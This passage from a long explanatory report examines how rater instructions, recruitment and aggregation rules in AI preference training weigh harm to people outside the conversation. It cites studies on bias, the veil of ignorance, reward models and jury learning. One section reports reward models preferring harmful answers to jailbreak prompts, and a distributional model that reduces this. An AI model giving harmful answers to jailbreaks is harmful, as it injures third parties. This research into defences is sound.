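| No lesson | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| Lesson | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Without the lesson, people rated the unfair decider as more moral than the fair one. With it, the two scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.12), and Lu and colleagues conclude that the lesson eliminated the bias. That standard is lenient, because an impartial judge should give the unfair decider a clearly lower score. More of the change came from higher scores for the fair decider (up 0.44) than from lower scores for the unfair one (down 0.29).

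Three further studies, with 2,239 participants in all, tested whether people judge more impartially when they have to justify themselves.

| Participants | What they expected to do | Score when they benefited | Score when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 967 | Half expected to explain their judgments in writing | 4.33 | 4.13 |
| 644 | Half expected a recorded interview about their reasons | 3.10 | 2.73 |
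| 628 | All expected an interview, and half had to appeal to norms of justice | 3.36 | 2.97 |

The bias appeared in every study, and the demand for reasons did not detectably reduce it in any of them. The study of 628 people had no group without this demand, so it shows only that adding norms of justice did not help. In the study of 644, even people who had not been told about an interview thought they would probably have to explain themselves, averaging 4.61 on a seven-point scale. Those who had been told averaged 5.50, so the contrast was fairly weak. A paid rater whose supervisor reads the explanations might feel more pressure.

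Still, the results give developers little reason to think that asking raters to write down their reasons will correct a bias. Lu and colleagues suggest that people who do not know what influenced their judgment can easily invent a respectable reason for it. A rater might defend the accusation by writing that the street's residents deserve a warning.

The last study combined the lesson with accountability, meaning that participants were asked for reasons. Its 641 participants judged people who had done something wrong, such as cheating in an exam or taking bribes, in imagined situations that either benefited the participant or did not. The bias remained, with scores of 3.04 and 2.67, and Lu and colleagues report that neither the lesson nor accountability reduced it. Of the tests behind that claim, they give figures only for the one of all three factors together (p = 0.89), which does not isolate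 the effect of the lesson.

Judging by the size of the bias, the lesson probably did not eliminate it, though it may have helped a little. The gap was 0.37 points, the same as in the study of 644 people, where nobody had the lesson. If the lesson had eliminated the bias in the half who read it, the overall gap should have fallen to about 0.19, which is only just inside the 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.56.

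Lu and colleagues attribute the different results to the comparison used in each study. The original study included a fair decider whom the lesson could benefit, whereas everybody in the last study had done something wrong. Choosing between the accusation and the milder post is more like the original study, since one option is fair but disappoints the user. When a rater scores a single harmful reply, the task is more like the last study. A lesson might therefore help more with comparisons than with single scores, but nobody in these studies rated model outputs.

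In the three larger studies with imagined situations, which included 1,913 people in total, imagining a benefit raised wrongdoers' moral scores by 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations. These results also weaken an earlier reason to expect little self-interest bias from paid raters, which was that students in small studies showed no detectable bias when they only imagined a benefit. Telling raters to imagine being the customer could therefore create some of the bias that a lesson would then have to remove.

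### Choosing without knowing one's position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know what position they would have in it. Someone who has an equal chance of being anyone the decision affects, and who cares only about their own expected outcome, will prefer the option with the highest average outcome. This amounts to giving everyone a weight of 1. In the neighbour example, the accusation is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5 compared with the milder post, so even a selfish person behind the veil would reject it.

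Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested the idea in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first considered what they would want if they might be any of the people involved, and then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. In one experiment, described in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), Americans chose whether to give a real $200 donation to cure two people of blindness in India or one person in the United States. Those who first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

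In a dilemma about a self-driving car, one group imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of nine pedestrians. A control group imagined the reverse odds, which required the same arithmetic and perspective-taking but did not give them an equal chance of being each person. The first group was more willing to sacrifice the passenger for the pedestrians, so imagining other people's positions was not enough to produce the effect.

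Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the exercise to a case where participants might favour people like themselves. A hospital has one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old patient arrives just before a 25-year-old. Either would live to 80 with the ventilator. The table shows how many people in the larger of two studies thought giving the ventilator to the younger patient was acceptable.

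| Participant's age | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65% | 63% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 55% |

The exercise removed most of the difference between younger and older people, although the oldest group had only 156 people. The exercise was also hard to follow. About 45% of the people assigned to it failed at least one comprehension check, compared with 13% of the control group, who had one check instead of two. These failures would be a serious problem in a task that raters repeat hundreds of times.

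The veil of ignorance does not always protect the person who suffers most. It also made people more willing to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Similarly, if 1,000 strangers each got 0.01 units of amusement from the post about the neighbour, their total benefit of 10 would outweigh his harm of 3. A developer who believes that nobody should be falsely accused for other people's entertainment needs a rule against such accusations in addition to the veil.

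More "utilitarian" answers to such dilemmas also do not prove greater concern for everyone. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not hold more impartial views about real questions of altruism. The donation experiment is better evidence for the veil because it involved helping distant people rather than being willing to kill someone.

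In a different set of experiments, the veil led people to favour the worst-off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for a game about harvesting trees. Each believed they were in a group of four players, some with denser fields than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the best fields.

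People who chose before learning their position were more likely to favour the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. This held even when they knew that the other players were bots. The effect was not detectable when the principles were shown as bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", which suggests that people need a principle explained in words.

Participants then received a new position and chose again. In the largest study of this basic version of the game, some who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

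This suggests using the veil of ignorance to write the rating rules, instead of applying it to every item. The people writing the guidelines could decide how to weigh a user's benefit against a third party's harm as if they didn't know which of the two they would be. This would take raters no extra time. But the guideline writers would consider only the positions they had listed, so they could still overlook harm to a neighbour whom nobody thought to include. They would also need some other way to judge how much a false accusation hurts.

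### Telling raters who is speaking

Some instructions change ratings by giving raters information that the item lacks. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, which detectors and raters often mistake for abuse. A detector trained on one widely used set of ratings flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. Such mistakes harm the tweet's author, who is absent when the rater decides.

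Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which software had estimated from the words, and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race.

| Tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Dialect | Race |
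|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", it could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", it offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information reduced the share of tweets that raters thought could offend someone, but only the instructions about race clearly changed whether raters were offended themselves. Better instructions can therefore protect an absent person by lowering harm ratings when raters would otherwise overestimate harm.

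The experiment does not show that the lower ratings were more accurate. The sample included tweets that earlier raters had labelled abusive, and the published averages combine these with harmless ones. Some raters may have correctly recognised friendly banter, while others may have excused an insult that hurt its target. Sap and colleagues also note that raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of them were White.

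### A form for recording who is harmed

If instructions leave out some of the people an output might affect, the simplest fix is to ask raters about them. A form could have raters list who might be affected, how many people that is, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The example below is untested, and its numbers are invented. It records how much more harm the public accusation would do than the milder post, in the same units as the user's benefit.

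| Who could suffer, and how | How many | How likely | How badly | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour, if people on the street shun him | 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.4 |
| The neighbour, if he loses his job | 1 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 3.0 |

The developer multiplies across each row, adds up the results and subtracts the total from the user's extra benefit of 2, which gives −1 and favours the milder post. Because the developer does the adding, the rater no longer decides how much weight the neighbour gets. A rater who cares little about him could still enter low numbers, so the form makes a weighting error harder to make but doesn't prevent it.

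Counting people separately also partly solves the problem of large groups, because raters can enter 10,000 victims without having to feel 10,000 times as much concern. But they would still have to guess how many people an answer about hiring affects, for example, and their guesses could differ by a factor of a hundred.

Small guesses can also change the result. If a rater puts the chance that people shun the neighbour at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the total harm falls to 1.8, which makes the accusation the better option by 0.2. Exact figures can make such a judgment look much better founded than it is.

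The form could also make raters flag harmless outputs, because people tend to fill in empty rows. A rater reading the milder post might imagine that each of 40 residents has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy, at a severity of 1. That adds up to 40 × 0.05 × 1 = 2, as much as the accusation's entire extra benefit to the user. A prominent "nobody" option might help, as might requiring raters to explain how the harm would happen. A developer would need to test the form on outputs known to be harmless as well as on harmful ones. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a general rise in suspicion for better attention to third parties.

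The form's easiest drawback to estimate is the time it adds. Suppose a comparison takes one minute and the form adds two. A budget that paid for 10,000 comparisons would then pay for about 3,300, and the margin of error on the share choosing an output would grow from about 1 percentage point to 1.7. Omission moves that share by 61 points in the neighbour example, so the form would be worth the added time if it worked, but only for requests that involve someone outside the conversation. Raters could skip it for other requests, such as a question about how to boil an egg.

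A language model could save time by drafting the list of people, as *SafetyAnalyst* does, and leaving the rater to correct it. But raters in a hurry might accept the draft uncorrected, and anyone the model missed would again be left out.

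## Whom to recruit as raters

Even when a form asks about third parties, the ratings depend on what the rater knows about them. If a developer assigns items to raters at random, most attacks on a small group will be rated only by people outside it.

### The odds of a random draw

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the rater pool, and k randomly chosen raters judge each item. Each rater is an outsider with probability 1 − p, so all of them are outsiders with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one rater belongs to the group is therefore

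1 − (1 − p)^k

| Raters per item | Group with 4.5% of the pool | Group with 13.4% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 21% | 51% |
| 10 | 37% | 76% |

The larger share is close to Black people's share of the US population. Even a group of this size has only about a 2% chance of making up a majority of the five raters. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, a developer would need 21 raters per item for the larger group and 66 for the smaller one.

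Training data often has just one rater per item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares public preference datasets and reports one rater per prompt in the data from Bai, Jones and colleagues.

A reward model learns from all the labels together, so it would still learn something from the group's judgments. But random assignment gives the group as little influence over ratings of attacks on itself as over ratings of soup recipes, although it bears nearly all the harm of the attacks. For the neighbour accused of theft, p is practically zero, and no sampling method will put him in the pool.

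### Representative samples

Online workers differ from the general population, so a developer may recruit a sample that matches the census on traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. This raises an underrepresented group's share of the pool, but only to its share of the population.

Such samples are also hard to get outside a few countries. When Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the platform Prolific could supply census-matched samples only in the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran 33 separate studies elsewhere so that countries with many online workers would not dominate the sample. In total, 1,500 people born in 75 countries had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

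Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a few people choosing one model for everybody. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the American data, samples of 100 White people tended to choose models that suited the whole population better than the models chosen by representative samples of 100, but suited non-White people worse. A developer who looked only at the national average would therefore have preferred the all-White sample.

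No choice of sample would have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the American data came first only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others. These figures measure how much people liked replies to their own messages, so we can't tell from them which samples would best protect people outside the conversation.

### Equal quotas and what identity predicts

A developer can instead recruit the same number of people from every group, which gives small groups more influence than their share of the population would. But the number of groups grows quickly with each characteristic added. The image study used 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Adding two categories of sexuality and four of religion would make 240 combinations, and 20 people in each would require 4,800 raters.

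A developer who sets quotas also assumes that a person's identity helps predict how that person will judge. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 of the people in Kumar's survey. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

The baseline program learned to predict each person's ratings from other ratings by the same person. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A control version had the same components but assigned people to groups at random. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with the baseline or the random groups. For women, the program scored 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with random ones, on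 a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100.

The baseline had already learned from each person's own ratings, so identity may have had little left to add. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five subjects, including offensive comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model to predict the ratings, with and without each person's age, gender, race and education. For new people, adding these details barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

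Demographic traits predict an individual's ratings poorly, but groups can still have different averages. Sap and colleagues found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between groups for anti-Black posts. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group only 58% of the time. The average of 50 people from the higher-scoring group would be higher than the average of 50 from the other about 93% of the time. Quotas can therefore make a large pool more balanced, but reserving one place among five raters mostly adds one more individual opinion.

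These results are also a weak test of how raters view attacks on their own group, because neither team selected items that targeted the person rating them. According to the earlier paper, identity should help more when the content concerns the groups in the model.

### Matching raters to items

To use the specialised pools that Goyal and colleagues recommended, a developer has to work out whom each item concerns and send it to raters from that group. This requires enough raters in each group who are willing to disclose their identity.

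The sorting is likely to fail on some of the items that need it most. Software that misses a coded insult will send it to the general pool, where the raters may miss it too. When an item concerns several groups, such as a joke about Muslim women, a developer has to decide whether to ask Muslims, women or only Muslim women.

Demographics don't reliably identify people who have experienced harms such as stalking, fraud and false accusation, so a developer might recruit these people directly. The usual method is a screening question, which gives applicants a reason to lie if the answer decides who gets the work. Suppose that 2% of applicants have been stalked and all of them say so, while 3% of the others falsely claim it. Only about 40% of those who pass would then have been stalked. Asking for proof would exclude many liars, but also victims who never went to the police.

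People who have experienced a harm don't necessarily rate it more accurately. Experience by itself made no detectable difference in the study by Munir and colleagues, and it can make people harsher once they have recovered. People whose experience is recent may estimate the harm better, but rating similar material is also more likely to distress them.

Trained experts are useful for questions that victims can't answer from their own experience. A woman whose former partner found her address knows what followed in her case, while a specialist in domestic abuse may know how often this happens and which harmless-looking details help an abuser find someone. But experts can misjudge how bad a harm feels, as doctors do with patients' pain, and they are too few and too expensive to rate everything. A developer could have them write guidelines and check a sample of the ratings.

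### Giving raters different answers to choose from

A varied pool has little effect if the replies that raters compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues, a Meta-led team, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected some of these replies to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the replies that 21 language models wrote in English matched only 41% of those preferences.

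When the researchers sampled four replies to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that expressed traditional values. This rose to 60% when they asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". They also trained models to favour particular values, using an AI judge to choose between the replies. Models fine-tuned on the usual replies beat the original model at expressing those values barely more often than chance, while models fine-tuned on the varied replies did so about 70–90% of the time.

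The team used this method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

The same problem affects third parties. If both replies accuse the neighbour by name, a rater who cares about him can't choose one that protects him. A developer could instruct the model to write at least one reply that considers the absent person, so that raters could show whether they prefer it.

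### Letting the public shape the rules

Some projects recruit people to help decide the rules, which takes far fewer people than rating every item. For *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans who were women, African American, Latino or Southeast Asian. Experts on hate speech listed the kinds of abuse each group faces, and the researchers used the lists to generate chatbot conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor extremely toxic. Participants rated the conversations alone, discussed them, and rated them again. The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and other experts checked that the rules were faithful to the comments.

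They then sorted these rules and three sets written by AI developers into ten categories. Some rules fell into more than one category, so the table gives each category's share of all classifications.

| Category | Anthropic's Claude | Google DeepMind's Sparrow | Meta's Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Respecting rights, such as privacy | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
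| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |

People from marginalised groups put less emphasis than developers on preventing harm, and asked above all for impartial and helpful answers. If developers neglected harm because they don't suffer it, we would expect the opposite. However, the researchers had kept the worst material out of the discussions, which probably left participants with less to object to. Counting rules also doesn't measure how strictly people want a model to follow each one. Participants did raise points that outsiders might miss, such as the use of "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants.

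Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, and they left open whether those rules would reduce harm more than developers' rules do. In an earlier project, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Anthropic had a representative sample of Americans deliberate about principles for AI, then fine-tuned a Claude model on the result, as CIP's *Community Models* describes. CIP has since built a framework that lets any group shape a model in a similar way.

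OpenAI has used public input to revise the Model Spec, its written rules for its products. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so this figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion.

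Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected participants' wish for political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass manipulation. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

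In the political case, OpenAI was stricter than the public about harm to people outside the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each reply without weighing wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion or, for erotica, children's safety. That omission could explain the result as well as participants giving outsiders too little weight could. Recruiting people from more countries does not fix a task that leaves those effects out.

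*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same survey, gives a clearer view of whose interests participants had in mind. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. *CoVal* also includes a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four popular criteria that did not conflict.

One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants a legal way to avoid hiring them. Under the short list, the model should warn him about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging job adverts aimed at men. The short list omits the full list's requirement for a clear moral objection to discrimination. Two of its four criteria appeal to the manager's interests, although the women he would turn away bear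 the harm.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. In a test with 982 people, 297 of them new, the reply that better met the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. This shows that the criteria capture some of what people like, but it doesn't show that they protect anyone. OpenAI says in its 2026 account of the Model Spec that it is investing in more public input of this kind.

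### People and animals a developer cannot recruit

Some people affected by a harm can't serve as raters, whatever the recruitment method. A developer can't ask a ten-year-old to read messages from an abuser, or ask people who haven't been born yet for their opinions. Developers can instead consult relatives, professionals, advocates or records of what happened in similar cases, each of which works better for some harms than for others.

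Relatives know the person and usually care about them. *CAREBench* used parents for this reason, and a parent may notice that a reply would frighten a six-year-old when a young rater without children would miss it. But relatives can have interests of their own. If a gay teenager asks whether to come out to hostile parents, those parents are poor judges of whether a reply harms the teenager. Older teenagers could rate mild examples themselves, with safeguards, and young adults could judge the rest from memory. But the young adults may remember such experiences as milder than they were, as the Cyberball players did.

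Professionals have seen many cases, so a child protection worker may recognise a friendly request for a girl's timetable as the start of something dangerous. But child protection workers mostly meet children whose cases went badly, so they may overestimate how often such a request leads to harm. They may also underestimate how bad the harm feels. Professionals' accounts of how a harm happens are probably more reliable than their estimates of its frequency or severity.

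Advocates may be the only people who will speak for animals or future generations. If a farmer asks for the cheapest legal way to house hens, most raters would think about the farmer's costs, while an animal welfare group could explain what each kind of cage does to the birds. But hens can't correct or dismiss a bad advocate. A group that opposes all farming might rate every answer as completely harmful, which would not help a developer choose between a cramped cage and a better one. Advocates would be more useful if they were asked for specific predictions that other experts can check, such as the rate of broken bones.

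Records of past harm are useful when nobody can identify the victims in advance. Suppose a chatbot writes a convincing email from a fake bank. The sender mails it to 10,000 people, and 50 of them lose £800 each, or £40,000 in total. A rater sees only a polite message, but records of past frauds could show that such emails cause large losses. Recorded losses can also be far too low. If one victim in ten reports the crime, the recorded total would be only £4,000. Multiplying by ten would correct this if those who report have typical losses, but people may be more likely to report large ones. For a new kind of fraud, there may be no records.

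All these substitutes help more with estimation errors than with weighting errors. Biologists can predict how a chemical will affect fish, and engineers can predict when a waste site will leak, but neither can determine how much the fish or the people of the twenty-third century should count. The developer has to choose those weights, and publishing them would at least let outsiders object.

### Objections to recruiting affected people

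Matched raters have to read attacks on their own group. Suppose 1,000 people provide five ratings for each of 100,000 items, and 2% of the items attack a group that includes 45 of the raters. Under random assignment, each of the 45 would read about 10 of these attacks. If the developer sent the attacks only to them, each would read about 222. Full matching multiplies exposure by 1/p, where p is the group's share of the rater pool, so members of the smallest groups would suffer most. If each attack received one rating from a matched rater and four from other people, each matched rater would read about 44. The experiments by Duan and colleagues suggest that a few direct ratings per item, combined with other people's predictions, can be enough.

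Developers can also reduce the exposure by choosing milder items. Bergman and colleagues did this in their focus groups, and they also gave content warnings and let participants skip questions or leave. They acknowledge that avoiding toxic material left gaps in their rules. Paid raters' consent is freer if they can refuse an item without losing money. A developer could limit how many attacks on a rater's own group that rater sees each day, and offer other work at the same rate after that.

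Privacy is another concern, because matching requires a record of who is gay, who is Muslim or who has survived abuse. A leak could put people in danger, especially where the law punishes them for who they are. Removing names may not be enough. In the 2025 experiments, Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details helped predict known raters' ratings mainly when a person's combination of details was unique and so identified the rater. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for personal information and banned users of the data from identifying participants, but say that risks remain. A developer could publish broad categories or group averages, and keep the details needed for matching separate from the ratings.

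Pay varies widely between projects. *PRISM* paid £9 an hour and *STELA* $75. *Community Alignment* paid between $28 and $90 depending on the person's country and education, so two people could receive different amounts for reading the same insult. Higher pay compensates raters for distressing work, but it can also attract people who need the money too much to stop when they should. A developer could address this by paying more and limiting the hours. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who provide feedback don't usually share in the profits it helps to create.

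One member can't speak for a whole group, and the weak link between identity and individual ratings supports this objection. Researchers can address it by recruiting several members who differ in age, class and politics, and by reporting how much they disagree. Recruiting nobody from the group would not solve the problem, because outsiders would then be speaking for the group.

Finally, a rater with a personal stake may be biased. Someone whose stalker used a search engine to find them might want chatbots to refuse every request for an address, even from an old friend sending a wedding invitation. But a rater who identifies with the user is biased too, and that bias is harder to notice when most of the pool shares it. In the focus groups, African American, Latino and Southeast Asian participants objected to chatbots biased for a group as well as against one, which is some evidence that affected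 people don't simply favour their own side.

A developer can limit the effect of partiality by asking raters to judge the harm but not whether the chatbot should answer. For example, people who have been stalked could describe what happens after an address gets out and estimate how bad it is. The developer could compare their estimates with police and court records, then weigh the harm against the benefit to users with ordinary reasons for asking.

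## How to combine ratings when few raters represent those harmed

A developer who has recruited raters from an affected group still has to combine everyone's ratings into one decision. The method for combining them, called the aggregation rule, can determine whether a small group's ratings affect that decision.

### One post under four rules

Suppose one group makes up 10% of the rater pool, and its members rate a post 3.5 for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Everyone else rates it 0.5. The developer acts on posts that score 2 or more.

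| Rule | Result | Action | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 0.8 | No | Every rater's equally |
| Majority vote | 10% for action | No | The larger side's |
| Equal weight per group | 2.0 | Only just | Every group's equally, whatever its size |
| Worst-off group's mean | 3.5 | Yes | The group reporting the most harm |

The mean is 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. Averaging assumes that a point on the scale stands for the same amount of harm whoever gives it. It takes strong feelings into account, but a group this small can't change the result much. If all its members had given the maximum of 4, the mean would have been 0.85. With scores of 3.5, they would have to make up half the pool to raise the mean to 2.

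In a majority vote, a rating of 3.5 counts the same as a rating of 2.1. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, note that the ratings a majority vote discards always come from people with the less popular opinion. These can be a third of the ratings with three raters, and nearly half with larger panels. They propose asking raters which of two items is more toxic, then combining the answers with Elo, the chess rating system. This was more accurate than majority voting in most of their simulations of subjective tasks. But they define the correct answer as the population's average opinion, so even a perfect version of their method would still score this post 0.8.

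Equal weight per group gives (3.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.0. Each member of the small group then counts nine times as much as any other rater. The result also depends on how the developer divides the raters into groups. If the developer split the other raters into nine groups of 10% instead of one group of 90%, equal weights would give 0.8 again.

The worst-off group's mean is 3.5, and low ratings from other groups can't lower it. Using this mean makes sense if the post attacks that group, since its members bear most of the harm, but less sense if they merely dislike the post. A developer who knows whom the post targets could use the targeted group's mean instead.

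### What a reward model does with a strong objection

Developers who train a reward model on pairwise choices are also using an aggregation rule, whether or not they meant to choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single reward model trained on the choices of different people ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An output's Borda count is how often raters prefer it to the alternatives:

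Borda(a) = average, over the other outputs b, of p(a preferred to b)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that an output with a higher actual win rate ends up with a higher reward. Training adjusts each output's reward until its predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate of output a is the average of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) over its rivals b. Every term rises with r(a), so matching a higher win rate requires a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any output any reward, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

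The Borda count limits how much a strong objection can matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count equals the average, over raters, of the share of outputs that each rater likes less. The most a rater can do against an output is rank it last. If a rater's opinions of the outputs follow a bell curve, the rater prefers an output two standard deviations below average to about 2% of the others, and one four standard deviations below to almost none. Doubling the strength of the objection therefore lowers that rater's contribution to the output's score by only about 2 percentage points.

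For example, suppose a joke is worth 0.5 more than a bland reply to each rater in the 90% majority, and 10 less to each rater in the 10% minority. On average, the joke does more harm than good, because 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority chooses the joke 62% of the time and the minority almost never does. The joke therefore wins 56% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.24 in its favour. If the joke were worth 100 less to each rater in the minority, the raters would make the same choices and the model would learn the same gap.

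Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for the few who need the money. The team also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each output from comparisons alone. To learn how strongly a minority objects, a developer has to ask raters for more information, such as a rating of severity, than a choice between two outputs provides.

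The Borda count can still protect a minority better than a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours outputs that most people find acceptable and marks down polarising ones. Suppose 90% of raters rank the original joke first and a gentler joke second, while the other 10% rank the gentler joke first and the original last. If the set contains n outputs, the gentler joke gets the higher Borda count when the minority's share is more than 1/n. For a 10% minority, the set must therefore contain at least 11 outputs. With 11, the original wins 90% of its comparisons and the gentler joke wins 91%.

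This protection is fragile, because the other nine outputs could all be paraphrases of one bland reply. Halpern and colleagues warn that reward models can be sensitive to such near-copies, which depend on what the chatbot happened to write, not on what anyone prefers. They also note that many prominent projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority vote (the Copeland rule). Under that rule, the original joke wins however many outputs there are.

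Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. They trained it on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons collected by Bai, Jones and colleagues, leaving out which question each rater had answered. They then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new model, which judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, preferred the harmful answer for 13%. This version recognised helpful answers to harmless prompts about as well as the standard model (66% compared with 68%).

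The disagreement in this test came from two different questions, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect a small group's objections. The developer also has to choose how far down the range to look. In the 10% example, the bottom 5% would reflect the small group's view, but the bottom 20% would also include some of the majority's.

### Predicting each rater

Another approach is to predict each rater's judgment separately and then combine the predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts as hateful or not, with about three people labelling each post. The researchers trained one language model with a separate output for each rater, so it could predict how all 18 would label a new post.

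They then took a majority vote of the 18 predictions. This vote matched the real majority labels better than a detector trained directly on those labels did. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the detector. The spread of the predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A developer could use this spread to send divisive posts to a human moderator.

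The method works badly for raters who have labelled few items. On a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled emotions in Reddit comments, it beat the standard detector on only two of six emotions. Without the 29 people with the fewest labels, it beat the detector on four. This matters for small groups, whose few members may not have rated much. The method can also be wrong about posts on which all the real raters agree. Everyone who labelled a post declaring it "OK to be a Nazi" called it hateful, but the method predicted that only 44% of raters would.

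*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping raters who tend to agree into clusters, then predicting each cluster's labels, gives better results with less computing. Clustering gives the model more data on each point of view, but a few people with an unusual objection could end up in a larger cluster that doesn't share it.

Neither approach changes the outcome of the 10% example if the last step is still a majority vote. But once a developer can predict how each rater would respond, they can try a different rule for combining the responses without collecting new ratings.

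### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose whose predicted judgments to use. They trained a model on the ratings in Kumar's survey to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system picks raters who fit this description, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median of the 100 averages.

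In the 10% example, a jury of 12 with s members of the small group gives the post an average score of

(3.5s + 0.5(12 − s)) / 12 = 0.5 + 0.25s

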